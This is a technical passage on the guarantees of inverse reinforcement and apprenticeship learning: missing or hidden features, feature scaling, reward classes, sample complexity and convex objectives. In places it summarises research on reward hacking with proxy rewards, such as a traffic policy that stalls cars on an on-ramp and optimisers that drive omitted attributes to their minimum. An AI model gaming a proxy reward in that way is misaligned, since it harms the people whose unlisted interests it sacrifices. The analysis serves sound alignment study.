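That is an extreme case, in which the expert and learner never do the same thing. If their occupancy measures coincide for 90% of the discounted time, the residual term shrinks to a tenth of its size. The general bound therefore overstates the risk when the learner resembles the expert more closely than the listed features require.

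A missing feature may also concern something the expert never does. Suppose the only feature is whether the car arrives at its destination. Expert and learner both arrive on 90% of their trips, so the feature gap is zero. The expert never harms anyone, but the learner causes harm on half its trips. If the true reward is arrival minus twice the harm, the expert earns 0.9 per trip and the learner earns 0.9 − 2 · 0.5 = −0.1. The difference in reward is 1 per trip, which is more than the expert's entire reward.

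Training does not reveal this failure. Every reward in the class gives the two drivers the same return, so the reward player cannot find one that separates them, and the algorithm stops after measuring no gap between expert and learner. The failure shows up only if someone compares the two on a quantity that is not in the feature list.

### Why recordings cannot show that the residual is small

Designers can't estimate b from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations contain no rewards. Suppose two worlds have the same roads and the same expert. In one of them harm lowers the reward by 2, and in the other it doesn't affect the reward and the expert avoids it out of habit. The recordings are identical, but the residual is zero in one world and large in the other. Any test that uses only the recordings must give the same result in both worlds, however many recordings there are.

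Assuming the expert is optimal does not help here. If nobody can arrive on more than 90% of trips, the expert is optimal in both worlds.

Even if someone scored every step of the recordings, the designers could fit the best weights and measure the residual only along the expert's path, and the learner may leave that path. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study this problem for agents that train on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. They consider all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy along the trajectories of a reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The correlation puts no limit on the reward for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

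For policies that stay within the states and actions of the reference policy, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return. We can apply it to imitation by taking the expert as the reference policy and the best-fitting linear reward as the proxy. If the learner matches the expert's features exactly, the proxy's contribution vanishes and the bound becomes

loss per step ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

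in units of the true reward's standard deviation along the expert's path. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative difference between the two occupancy measures, weighted by the expert's. For example, let the learner spend 50% more time than the expert in one half of the expert's situations and 50% less in the other half. Then √χ² is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.9 limits the loss to 0.22 standard deviations per step.

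This bound tolerates large residuals better than the bound with b, because a large residual in a rare situation has little effect on it. But in the harm example χ² is infinite because the expert spends no time in harmful situations, so the bound guarantees nothing in the case where designers need it.

Ratings of the learner's own trips are much more informative. If half the trips cause harm, the chance that ten rated trips all look fine is about one in a thousand. Rarer harm takes more ratings to detect. To be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in a thousand causes harm, the designers need about 3,000 rated trips, all harmless. The rater has to recognise harm when they see it but doesn't have to be able to write it down as a feature.

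### When the learner sees only some of the features

In many applications the expert and the learner have different information. A human driver may notice that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, while the car has only distance sensors and cameras. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much this can cost. In their model the true reward is linear in k features, with a weight vector w* of length 1. The learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop some features or blend several into one. They define the teaching risk as

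ρ(A; w*) = the maximum of w* · v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.

A vector v with Av = 0 is a difference in feature totals that the learner cannot observe, so the teaching risk is the largest loss of reward that an unobservable difference of length 1 can cause. It equals the length of the component of w* in the unobservable directions. If A only hides some features, this is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. In the harm example, the weights 1 and −2 become 0.447 and −0.894 after scaling to length 1, and hiding the harm gives a teaching risk of 0.894.

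Suppose the learner matches the expert's visible totals to within ε. Haug and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is then less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D.

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector with no invisible component. For instance, if a sensor reports a feature at a tenth of its true size and A leaves the other visible features unchanged, σ(A) is 0.1, and an error in the visible totals may count tenfold.

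Like the residual bound, this bound is the sum of a term for the matched part and a term for the rest. When the visible totals match exactly, D can be replaced by the actual distance between the two policies' feature totals. In the harm example, that distance is 0.5, so the bound is 0.894 · 0.5 = 0.447. This equals the true gap, which is 1 before rescaling.

In one of the paper's examples, the learner has a better worst case when it imitates a worse expert. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each trip starts in a random cell, and at every step the agent moves one cell left or right. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. Its mirror image goes left and earns −0.75, but both policies spend equally little time in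 the middle cell, so the learner may pick either. If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, it earns only 0.25 per step. The learner may still pick the mirror image of that policy, but this earns −0.25 instead of −0.75.

To test whether teaching risk predicts performance, Haug and colleagues used 20 by 20 grids divided into 100 small blocks, with one feature per block and random reward weights. They gave learners random matrices with 1 to 100 rows and ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method on an optimal expert's feature expectations. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. But many learners did well despite a high risk, so the bound was much too pessimistic for typical cases. It was especially pessimistic with little discounting, because a learner can then do well by knowing about just one rewarding place, even a distant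 one.

If the teacher can reveal features, for example by installing a sensor, it can use the teaching risk to choose which to reveal next. It must choose from a fixed list, because otherwise it could reveal w* · φ, the reward itself. The paper's algorithm computes the remaining risk for each candidate and reveals the one that reduces it most. Suppose three features are hidden, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the risk is 0.68. Revealing the feature with weight 0.6 lowers the risk to 0.32, whereas revealing the one with weight 0.1 hardly changes it.

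On grids with a few valuable cells and a few penalized obstacles, the algorithm mostly revealed those cells first. Across 100 random grids with 70 available features, it clearly beat choosing features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature and picked the one with the best result, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

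The teaching risk is less useful to an engineer who does not know the reward, since computing it requires the true weights. It also ignores the dynamics, so a hidden feature that no policy can influence, such as the weather on a driver's route, still raises the risk if its weight is large.

Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. A learner that knows the dynamics could therefore test its features by searching for a reward under which the expert is optimal. If it finds none, it can conclude that either a feature is missing or the expert is not optimal.

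However, the proof assumes that the attainable feature expectations form a set with a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, the set has flat faces and corners, and the conclusion can fail. Suppose two features matter equally, and policies can set each feature's total anywhere between 0 and 1. The best expert reaches (1, 1). To a learner that sees only one of the features, the expert looks optimal because 1 is the highest possible total, yet the teaching risk is 0.71. A successful search therefore does not show that the list of features is complete, though a failed one is still evidence of a problem.

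### Matching an expert and maximising a proxy

Much of the worry about missing features concerns systems that maximise the features they are given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because reducing it always frees resources for the attributes in the objective.

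This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact for every u). Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. By the same theorem, compactness is also necessary for such a general result.

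Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement reaches 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

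If an expert achieves the ideal 5 of each feature, a learner that matches its revenue and engagement uses half the budget. The rest is enough for 5 each of diversity and well-being, but the objective gives the learner no reason to raise or lower either. If neither can be negative, the total can be anywhere from 10 to 20. At 10, the learner does worse than the maximiser, although its loss is only possible while the maximiser's is inevitable.

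Imitation does push the learner to sacrifice omitted attributes in two situations. The first is when the learner is less capable than the expert. With a budget of 50 instead of 100, it can match revenue and engagement only by letting diversity and well-being fall to zero. Similarly, if safety distance is not on the list, a car that reacts more slowly than its human expert may have to reduce that distance to match the expert's speed. The second is when designers fix the signs of the weights in order to beat the expert. The solver then maximises the smallest margin over the expert on the listed features, and it will sacrifice anything not on the list to increase that margin. An engineer who doubts that the list is complete should aim to match the expert's totals, not exceed them.

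Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the robot keeps all omitted attributes at their starting values, because every gain in the objective is then a true gain. The equivalent in imitation is to match the expert's whole occupancy measure, which fixes the expected total of every attribute, listed or not. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a similar idea to systems that maximise a proxy. In one of its traffic simulations, the maximising policy stops cars indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proposes penalising a policy for moving its occupancy measure away from that of a trusted base policy, and proves a lower bound on the resulting improvement in true reward. Matching k feature totals does not by itself keep the learner's occupancy measure this close to the expert's.

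Feature matching protects against wrong weights on the right features. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal, which has no value in itself, or go on to a terminal goal with a large reward M. After the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward wrongly gives even M/20 for being at the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there forever. A learner that matches an expert's time at both goals can't make this mistake, because it doesn't rely on any one set of weights.

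### The wrong scale

A complete list can still fail if its units are wrong. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee silently assumes the right scale for every feature. In their example two features have equal weights. The expert's totals are 0 and some positive number m, and the learner's are −ε and m. (The paper prints 0 for the learner's second total, but its formula needs the expert's value.) Now multiply the features by λ₁ and λ₂ and leave the weights as they are. The learner's return divided by the expert's becomes

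1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/m.

With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, the ratio is 0.9 on the original scale, but it falls to −9 if λ₁ is 100 times λ₂. A learner that appears close to the expert in the algorithm's units then has a strongly negative return in the true units.

The objection is correct, but it does not refute the theorem. Multiplying a feature while keeping its weight changes the reward function, and in the algorithm's units the new reward has a much longer weight vector. The inequality behind feature matching still bounds the gap by that length times ε, but the assumption that the length is at most 1 fails, as it did for the driver who weighted a collision 1,000 times as heavily as a second in the right-hand lane. The scale would make no difference if the learner matched the features exactly, but real matching is approximate, and the units determine which errors the solver treats as small.

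Designers can deal with this by multiplying each feature beforehand by the largest weight it could plausibly have. The solver then prioritizes the features where errors could matter most. However, the number of demonstrations required by the worst-case formula grows with the square of a feature's range, so a collision feature that counts 1,000 times as much needs a million times as many demonstrations for the same absolute accuracy. The real requirement is lower because good drivers rarely collide, but guaranteeing against a penalty that large still takes many demonstrations.

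Neu and Szepesvári also tested the max-margin method on 10 by 10 grids with five features. They measured error as the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a random invertible linear transformation, and 0.247 after they added random noise of up to half each feature's maximum. Their own method, which adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the expert's actions, had errors of 0.005, 0 and 0.016 in the same three cases.

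These numbers only partly support the warning. The max-margin method guarantees a similar return, not similar actions, and Neu and Szepesvári did not report returns. The increase from 0.047 to 0.070 is also small compared with the standard deviation of 0.148 for the original features. The noise had a larger effect, but besides changing the scale, it can take the true reward out of the class, leaving a residual.

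### An expert the learner cannot match

The theorems also assume that the learner has some policy that can match the expert. In the Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning and mimicry, Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's method with his own proposal for training AI systems by imitation, and describes a video game in which this assumption fails. The human sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do, though it can score as many points as the human. Since collecting stars distinguishes the human from the learner so well, the reward player may settle on a reward for collecting them. A learner that trains on this reward keeps trying for stars it will never get and may score very few points.

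The seriousness of this problem depends on how the method chooses its final policy. If no policy ever collects a star, all policies tie under a reward for stars alone, and the planner may well return a useless one. Choosing the mixture nearest to the expert's totals avoids this, because giving up points would not bring the mixture's star total any closer to the expert's.

But the problem returns even with partial success. Suppose the human's totals are 80 for points and 50 for stars, on scales from 0 to 100. One of the learner's policies ignores the stars and gets (80, 0), and another pursues them and gets (40, 20). The mixture nearest to the human's totals uses each policy half the time and gets (60, 10). Its distance from those totals is 44.7, compared with 50 for the policy that ignores the stars, so the mixture has a smaller worst-case gap over the unit ball. If only points matter, the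 learner has given up 20 points to do better on a feature that has no value.

Unlike a missing feature, this failure is visible. The distance to the expert levels off well above zero, and the reward player's final weights show which features are responsible. A weaker guarantee still holds because the remaining distance bounds the gap, but that bound may be too large to be useful.

Christiano's remedy is to change how the expert plays. The human inspects what the reward player has learned, which for a linear reward may only require looking at the weights. The human then plays for the highest score while avoiding the behavior that identifies a human, which here means leaving the stars alone. The reward player trains again on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats until the human and the learner differ only in performance that the learner can reach.

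The new guarantee is relative to the modified expert, so it is only as good as the human's play without stars. If stars were valuable, the human has knowingly given up some of that value. Deleting the star feature from the list would have a similar effect on training, but the designers would be making the judgement without the expert. The remedy requires an expert who is still available, so it cannot be used with old recordings. Christiano also points out that a human may find it hard to move like an AI system. He suggests having the human direct a computer-controlled character with instructions such as going to a certain point, so that the demonstrations consist of movements the learner can reproduce.

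### Certificates for a finished policy

Designers often have a trained policy and a few recordings of an expert, and want to know how bad the policy could be. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) compares two bounds. One, the worst-case feature-count bound, is the largest difference in any single feature between the expert's recorded totals and the policy's. The policy's loss relative to an optimal policy is at most this difference if the expert is optimal, the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, and the recorded totals are accurate.

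Their alternative is to estimate which rewards are likely given the recordings. They assume that the expert usually prefers actions with a higher expected return, and a parameter c sets how reliably. From this model they sample many weight vectors that fit the observed actions. For each sample they compute the policy's loss relative to the best policy under those weights. They then report a value that, with 95% confidence, exceeds the loss in at least 95% of the cases.

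In 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, Brown and Niekum compared this probabilistic bound with a theoretical one based on Syed and Schapire's analysis:

| Demonstrations | Probabilistic bound | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring the theoretical bound down to 0.94. Every cell has exactly one feature and the absolute weights add up to 1, so the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and no policy can lose more than 10. This makes all three of the theoretical bound's values in the table uninformative. The probabilistic bound was above the true loss in 98% of cases.

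The feature-count bound can mislead even when the features are right, as a driving experiment shows. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes and used both bounds to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Probabilistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
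| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last. That policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the worst-case reward can weight this difference as heavily as any other. Collisions take up less time than lane positions, so they hardly affect the bound, which is again a problem of scale. The probabilistic bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstrator's actions make it unlikely that lanes matter more than collisions.

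The improvement comes from a stronger assumption about the expert. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time but set c to 50, which treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect, the probabilistic bound often fell below the true loss. The bound was accurate with c between 1 and 10, but they leave open how to choose c for a particular expert, so a designer could set it too high and underestimate the loss.

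Both bounds also assume that the true reward is linear in the known features, so neither covers a residual, the part of the reward that those features miss. In the harm example, arrival is the only feature and nobody can arrive on more than 90% of trips. Both bounds then approach zero as demonstrations accumulate, even for a driver who causes harm on every second trip.

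## Choosing a nonlinear reward class that keeps the guarantee

A driver should signal when she turns and at no other time. One feature is 1 while the car is turning, and another is 1 while the indicator is on. In an invented example, the expert spends half her time turning with the indicator on, with features (1, 1), and half going straight with it off, (0, 0). The learner spends half its time turning without signalling, (1, 0), and half signalling without turning, (0, 1). Both average 0.5 on each feature, so they earn the same average reward under any linear reward. But if the true reward is the product of the two features, which is 1 only on signalled turns, the expert earns 0.5 per step on average and the learner earns 0.

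Adding the product as a third feature fixes this. The averages become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the expert and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the learner, and the reward player immediately finds the difference. Everything proved for linear rewards still applies to the longer list. But if the designers don't know which combination matters, they have to enlarge the reward class until it probably contains the right one, and accept the drawbacks of a larger class.

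### What carries over from the linear case

The game's payoff, Σ (dₑ − dₗ) r, is bilinear in the reward function and the learner's occupancy measure, even when the reward is nonlinear in the features.

Convexity needs more care. Linear rewards with bounded weights form a convex set, but many nonlinear classes do not. For instance, the average of two neural networks with 100 hidden units each is in general a network with 200, so it lies outside the class of 100-unit networks. Fortunately the worst-case gap is the same with or without such averages. The gap under λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂ is

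λ · (gap under r₁) + (1 − λ) · (gap under r₂),

which is never more than the larger of the two. The worst-case gap over a class therefore equals the worst-case gap over its convex hull, and a bound proved for the class covers all the averages for free.

The minimax theorem can then be applied to the hull instead of the class. A standard version, due to Sion, requires that both players' sets are convex, that at least one is compact (in finitely many dimensions, closed and bounded), and that the payoff is linear and continuous in each player's choice. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures meet these conditions. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that they form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. The reward class then only has to be bounded. For continuous states, the compact set is usually the reward class. *Of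 Moments and Matching* assumes a convex, compact, finite-dimensional class that contains the negative of each of its members, and extends its results to some infinite-dimensional classes defined by kernels.

Anyone who checks the guarantee one reward at a time has to check the whole hull, including averages of the rewards in the class. Suppose the class contains two rewards, the first feature alone and the second alone. The available policies have feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert, who is more capable, has (0.6, 0.6). Under each reward, some policy earns 1 and beats the expert. But under the average of the two rewards, every policy earns 0.5 and the expert earns 0.6, so no mixture of policies can match the expert under both rewards.

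The main problem with a non-convex reward class is that the worst reward is harder to find. If the reward player gets stuck at a reward that is not close to the worst, the gap it finds is too small, and the learner appears to satisfy a guarantee that it does not. Proofs avoid this problem by assumption. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a convex reward class as an input to its algorithm. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) assumes that the reward player uses a no-regret method with a stated optimisation error.

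### The price of a million products

The hull is also why a long feature list can require few extra demonstrations. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the reward class is the hull of the k features and their negatives, so only k averages have to be accurate. The bound for linear rewards, 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations, therefore holds for any k functions with values between 0 and 1, however complicated.

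With 20 on/off features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,340 demonstrations. Suppose we add the product of every subset of the features, where each product is 1 when all the features in its subset are on. There are 2²⁰ products, roughly a million. The list becomes about 50,000 times as long, but the bound is only 2.6 times as large, at about 3,510 demonstrations.

This is less of a bargain than it looks, because the total weight is still capped at 1. Suppose the true reward penalises every mismatch between turning and signalling. A mismatch is the exclusive-or of the two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on:

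x XOR y = x + y − 2xy.

The absolute weights add up to 4, so a class that covers this reward has to allow a total weight of 4. An error in a feature total can then count four times as much, so it has to be a quarter of the size to keep the same guarantee. This requires 16 times as many demonstrations, or about 56,000.

The weight needed can grow much larger when more features are involved. In the list of products, the exclusive-or of all 20 features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on, needs a total weight of about 1.7 billion. If the designers list the exclusive-ors of all subsets instead, each of these rewards has weight 1. The product xy then needs a weight of only 1.5, and even the product of all 20 features needs no more than 2. Both lists have about a million entries and can express exactly the same functions, but they differ greatly in which functions need little weight.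 Designers who suspect that the reward depends on mismatches between features should therefore list the exclusive-ors.

The computation can also become impractical. In each round the reward player has to find the largest difference among a million totals, which a computer does quickly for 20 features. Going to 40 features raises the number of demonstrations needed only to about 6,280, but it raises the number of products to about a trillion, and no efficient way is known to find the largest difference in general. A sensible compromise is to stop at pairs. Twenty features and their 190 pairwise products need about 1,810 demonstrations at a total weight of 1. They need about 29,000 at a total weight of 4, which is enough weight to express a mismatch between any two features.

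### Measuring the size of an infinite class

Most nonlinear classes are not the hull of a finite list. There are two common ways to measure their size.

Li and colleagues define the covering number of a reward class as the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every reward in the class is within κ of some function in the collection at every input. The designers can treat that collection as the finite list. Replacing a reward with its approximation changes the expert's and the learner's returns by at most κ/(1 − γ) each, so a small κ does little harm. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the logarithm of the covering number.

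Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the m recordings and label it +1 or −1. Then look for the reward whose totals agree best with the labels:

Rₘ = E[ max over r of (1/m) Σ σᵢ Gᵢ(r) ],

where σᵢ is the label of recording i and Gᵢ(r) is its discounted total reward. The labels are meaningless, so a class that fits them well will also find differences between expert and learner that exist only in this batch of recordings. On average, the largest error in the expert's estimated return over the whole class is at most 2Rₘ.

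A kernel ball shows the method at work. A kernel K(x, y) is a similarity score that equals the dot product of two long, possibly infinite, feature vectors, which nobody has to compute. The class contains all rewards w · φ(x) with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. If no recording's feature total is longer than B, the best w simply points along the sum of the labelled totals. The cross terms in the squared length of that sum cancel on average, which leaves

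Rₘ ≤ W · B / √m.

The bound does not depend on the number of features, which can be infinite. If the feature vector at each step has length at most 1 and γ = 0.9, then B is 10. For W = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,800 demonstrations are then enough, according to a standard concentration inequality applied directly to the error in the average feature total.

### Five classes and the distances they control

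If a reward class contains the negative of each of its rewards (or 1 − r for each reward r, when values lie between 0 and 1), its worst-case gap is a distance between the two occupancy measures. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) call it the R-distance, where R is the reward class. Statisticians already knew several such distances.

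| Reward class | Distance it controls | Demonstrations, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at most W on k features between 0 and 1 | Largest difference in one feature total | W² log k / ((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Kernel ball of radius W | Maximum mean discrepancy | W² / ((1−γ)²ε²) |
| Lipschitz functions of p > 2 continuous features | Wasserstein distance | (L / ((1−γ)ε))ᵖ |
| All functions between 0 and 1 on n distinct inputs | Total variation | n / ((1−γ)²ε²) |
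| Neural networks with width d, depth D and bounded layers | Largest difference that such a network can detect | d²D / ε², ignoring logarithms, with ε per step and long recordings counted several times |

**Kernel balls.** Maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the average feature vectors of expert and learner. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that the number of samples needed to estimate it does not depend on the dimension of the data, and *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) gives a closed-form estimator. The reward player does not have to search for the worst reward, because its value at an input x is proportional to the average similarity of x to the expert's data minus its average similarity to the learner's.

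However, a kernel reduces the number of demonstrations needed only if the true reward has a short weight vector. The kernel that multiplies (1 + xᵢyᵢ) over 20 on/off features covers all of their roughly one million products and takes only 20 multiplications to evaluate. To keep its feature vectors no longer than 1, the designers have to divide every product by 1,024. The reward for a signalled turn then needs a weight vector of length 1,024, which multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about a million.

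**Lipschitz functions.** A Lipschitz reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs, a natural assumption for quantities such as speed. The corresponding Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. This class needs no feature list beyond the coordinates used to measure distance.

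The drawback is the exponent p in the table. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) lists this dependence on dimension as an obstacle to using the distance. If the required accuracy is a tenth of the range, the formula gives on the order of 1,000 demonstrations for three features and 10²⁰ for 20. Also, when the features are on/off and L = 1, smoothness doesn't exclude any reward between 0 and 1, including the exclusive-or of all 20 features, because any two different settings are at least 1 apart.

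For the class of **all bounded functions**, total variation measures the gap between expert and learner. It is the largest difference in the share of time the two spend in any set of situations. Twenty on/off features have 2²⁰ settings. The corners of the class are the rewards that give each setting either 0 or 1, and the natural logarithm of their number is about 727,000. With that value, the bound above gives 145 million demonstrations.

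For continuous states, total variation doesn't work for comparing samples. Two finite samples almost never share a point, so, as *Computational Optimal Transport* explains, the total variation between them stays at its maximum however large the samples are. In imitation learning, the reward player can assign 1 to exactly the camera images in the recordings and 0 to everything else, and even the expert would score poorly under that reward on another day.

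**Neural networks.** Chen and colleagues bound how far the learner's worst-case gap can exceed the best attainable one. The excess is at most of order

B · √( log N / (nT/ζ) ),

plus a term for the confidence level and the solver's error. B bounds the reward, N is the covering number of the class, n counts the recordings and T is their length. The number ζ reflects how long the expert's behaviour takes to forget its starting point. A long recording thus counts as many nearly independent ones, unlike in the bound for discounted returns, where each counts once. The price is an assumption that this forgetting happens exponentially fast, and the theorem concerns average reward per step.

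For networks in which no layer can lengthen its input, log N is of order d²D up to logarithms. The resulting bound is loose in the paper's own experiments, which used 500 recordings and a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Even if each recording had 1,000 independent steps, the formula would give a value above 8 before including any constant. The average rewards of two policies can't differ by more than about 2.8 in this class, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that size, although the learners did well in practice. On the three tasks tested, the full network did only slightly better than one with its first two layers frozen at random values. The frozen version is linear in its trainable weights, so it gives a convex reward class.

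Chen and colleagues describe the choice between classes as a trade-off. A small Wasserstein distance implies that two policies are nearly the same, while a small network may not distinguish policies that are far apart. But a class that can distinguish all policies needs too many recordings to generalise. Enlarging the class is worthwhile as long as it lowers the residual term, 2b/(1 − γ), by more than it raises the bound on the worst-case gap. The recordings do not reveal b, so the designers have to justify their choice of class using what they know about the task.

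### Can any method do better?

The demonstration requirements above come from estimating the expert's return under every reward in the class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Provably and practically efficient adversarial imitation learning* that a learner can also handle unknown dynamics with polynomially many samples when both rewards and value functions come from general classes. Li and colleagues summarise the number of demonstrations needed as log|R|/ε², where |R| is the size or covering number of the reward class and returns lie between 0 and 1.

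Their own algorithm improves this to σ² log|R|/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. If that return has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 25 times smaller than for an expert whose return varies as much as possible. They also prove that on some problems no method can succeed with fewer than about σ²/ε² demonstrations. The two bounds differ by a factor of log|R|, and how much a larger class must increase the number of demonstrations in general is still an open question. Some increase is unavoidable, because a learner that must cover all bounded rewards needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states, even if it knows the dynamics.

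If the expert's actions are deterministic, designers can avoid choosing a reward class by copying those actions directly. Li and colleagues cite a result that this takes about log|Π|/ε demonstrations, where Π is a class of policies that contains the expert's. The designers then need a correct policy class, which may be no easier to defend than a correct reward class.

Zhou and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/ε for general convex reward classes and even for experts who act at random, but for a different quantity. Their reward player pays a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's time, and the policy player pays for departing from a reference policy. Suppose the resulting regularised gap is at most ε′, and leave the policy's penalty aside. Let q be the penalty for a reward r. If the class also contains r scaled down by a factor c, then

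c · gap − c²q ≤ ε′, so gap ≤ ε′/c + cq.

The best choice of c gives a gap of at most 2√(qε′). Because of the square root, the bound on the ordinary gap has the usual rate again. The authors attribute the fast rate to the regularised objective and see no conflict with the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

A reward for signalled turns is nonlinear in the features, but it still assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers. Some goals do not take the form of a sum over steps.

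Goals that depend on the order of events, such as refueling a van only after it delivers its parcel, are the easiest to handle. Adding a "parcel delivered" flag to the state turns this goal into an ordinary reward. The recordings must show the flag and the learner must be able to act on it, and each additional flag doubles the number of states.

Other goals concern the occupancy measure as a whole. For example, a patrol car that can choose its district at every step might need to spend 60% of its time in the north of a city and 40% in the south. A penalty of (x − 0.6)², where x is the share of time in the north, expresses this goal, but no reward per step does. If one district has a higher reward, the best policy is to always go there, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good.

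This is a convex Markov decision process, in which the aim is to minimise a convex function f of the occupancy measure (here scaled to add up to 1). Zahavy and colleagues prove that some such goals match no reward per step, and show how to solve them with ordinary reinforcement learning anyway. Any well-behaved convex function can be written as

f(d) = max over λ of ( λ · d − f*(λ) ),

where f*, the Fenchel conjugate of f, works like a fee for choosing λ. The no-regret game then works as before, with a cost player who picks λ and a policy player who maximises the reward −λ. Imitation is itself a special case, because the worst-case gap is a maximum of linear functions of the learner's occupancy measure and therefore convex.

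An imitation guarantee can even cover a convex cost that nobody has written down. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

f(dₗ) − f(dₑ) ≤ Σ (dₗ − dₑ) ∇f(dₗ),

where ∇f(dₗ) is the slope of f at the learner's occupancy measure. The right-hand side is the imitation gap under the reward −∇f(dₗ). If that reward is in the class, the worst-case guarantee bounds the extra cost. Let the expert patrol the north 60% of the time and the learner 50%. The slope is −0.2, so the bound is 0.02, and the actual extra cost is 0.01. The class only needs the feature "in the north". A smooth cost that is not convex works too, provided the slopes at all points between the two occupancy measures give rewards in the class. Convexity matters more when f is known and the learner has to optimise it. For a non-convex f, the method of Zahavy and colleagues yields only an upper and a lower bound on the optimum.

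Risk is harder because it depends on how the return varies from trip to trip, which the occupancy measure does not determine. Suppose the first part of a trip earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both cases lead to the same junction, where the driver chooses a last stretch worth 0 or 1. The expert always chooses the stretch that brings her total to 1. A learner without memory can match her occupancy measure by choosing each stretch half the time, but its total is then 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Changing how often it picks each stretch does not help, since its total would still differ from 1 by 0.5 on average.

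*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* proves that three steps are enough for such a gap to occur, and proposes matching the whole distribution of returns in Wasserstein distance. If that distance is ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, and the average returns over the worst fraction α of trips differ by at most ε/α, which is 20ε for the worst 5%. Total variation would again be too strict, because in some problems with 11 states and 10 steps, nearly a billion recordings leave an average error of at least 0.18, even if the learner knows the dynamics and the reward.

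If the reward is known, the policy can be allowed to depend on the reward collected so far. There is always a policy of this kind that matches the expert's return distribution exactly, and rounding the running total keeps the memory small. Simulations tested this on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, using experts whose actions depended on the past. With 10,000 recordings, plain copying without memory still had an average distance of 0.068, while copying with a running total reached 0.005. When the expert used no memory, plain copying was slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004.

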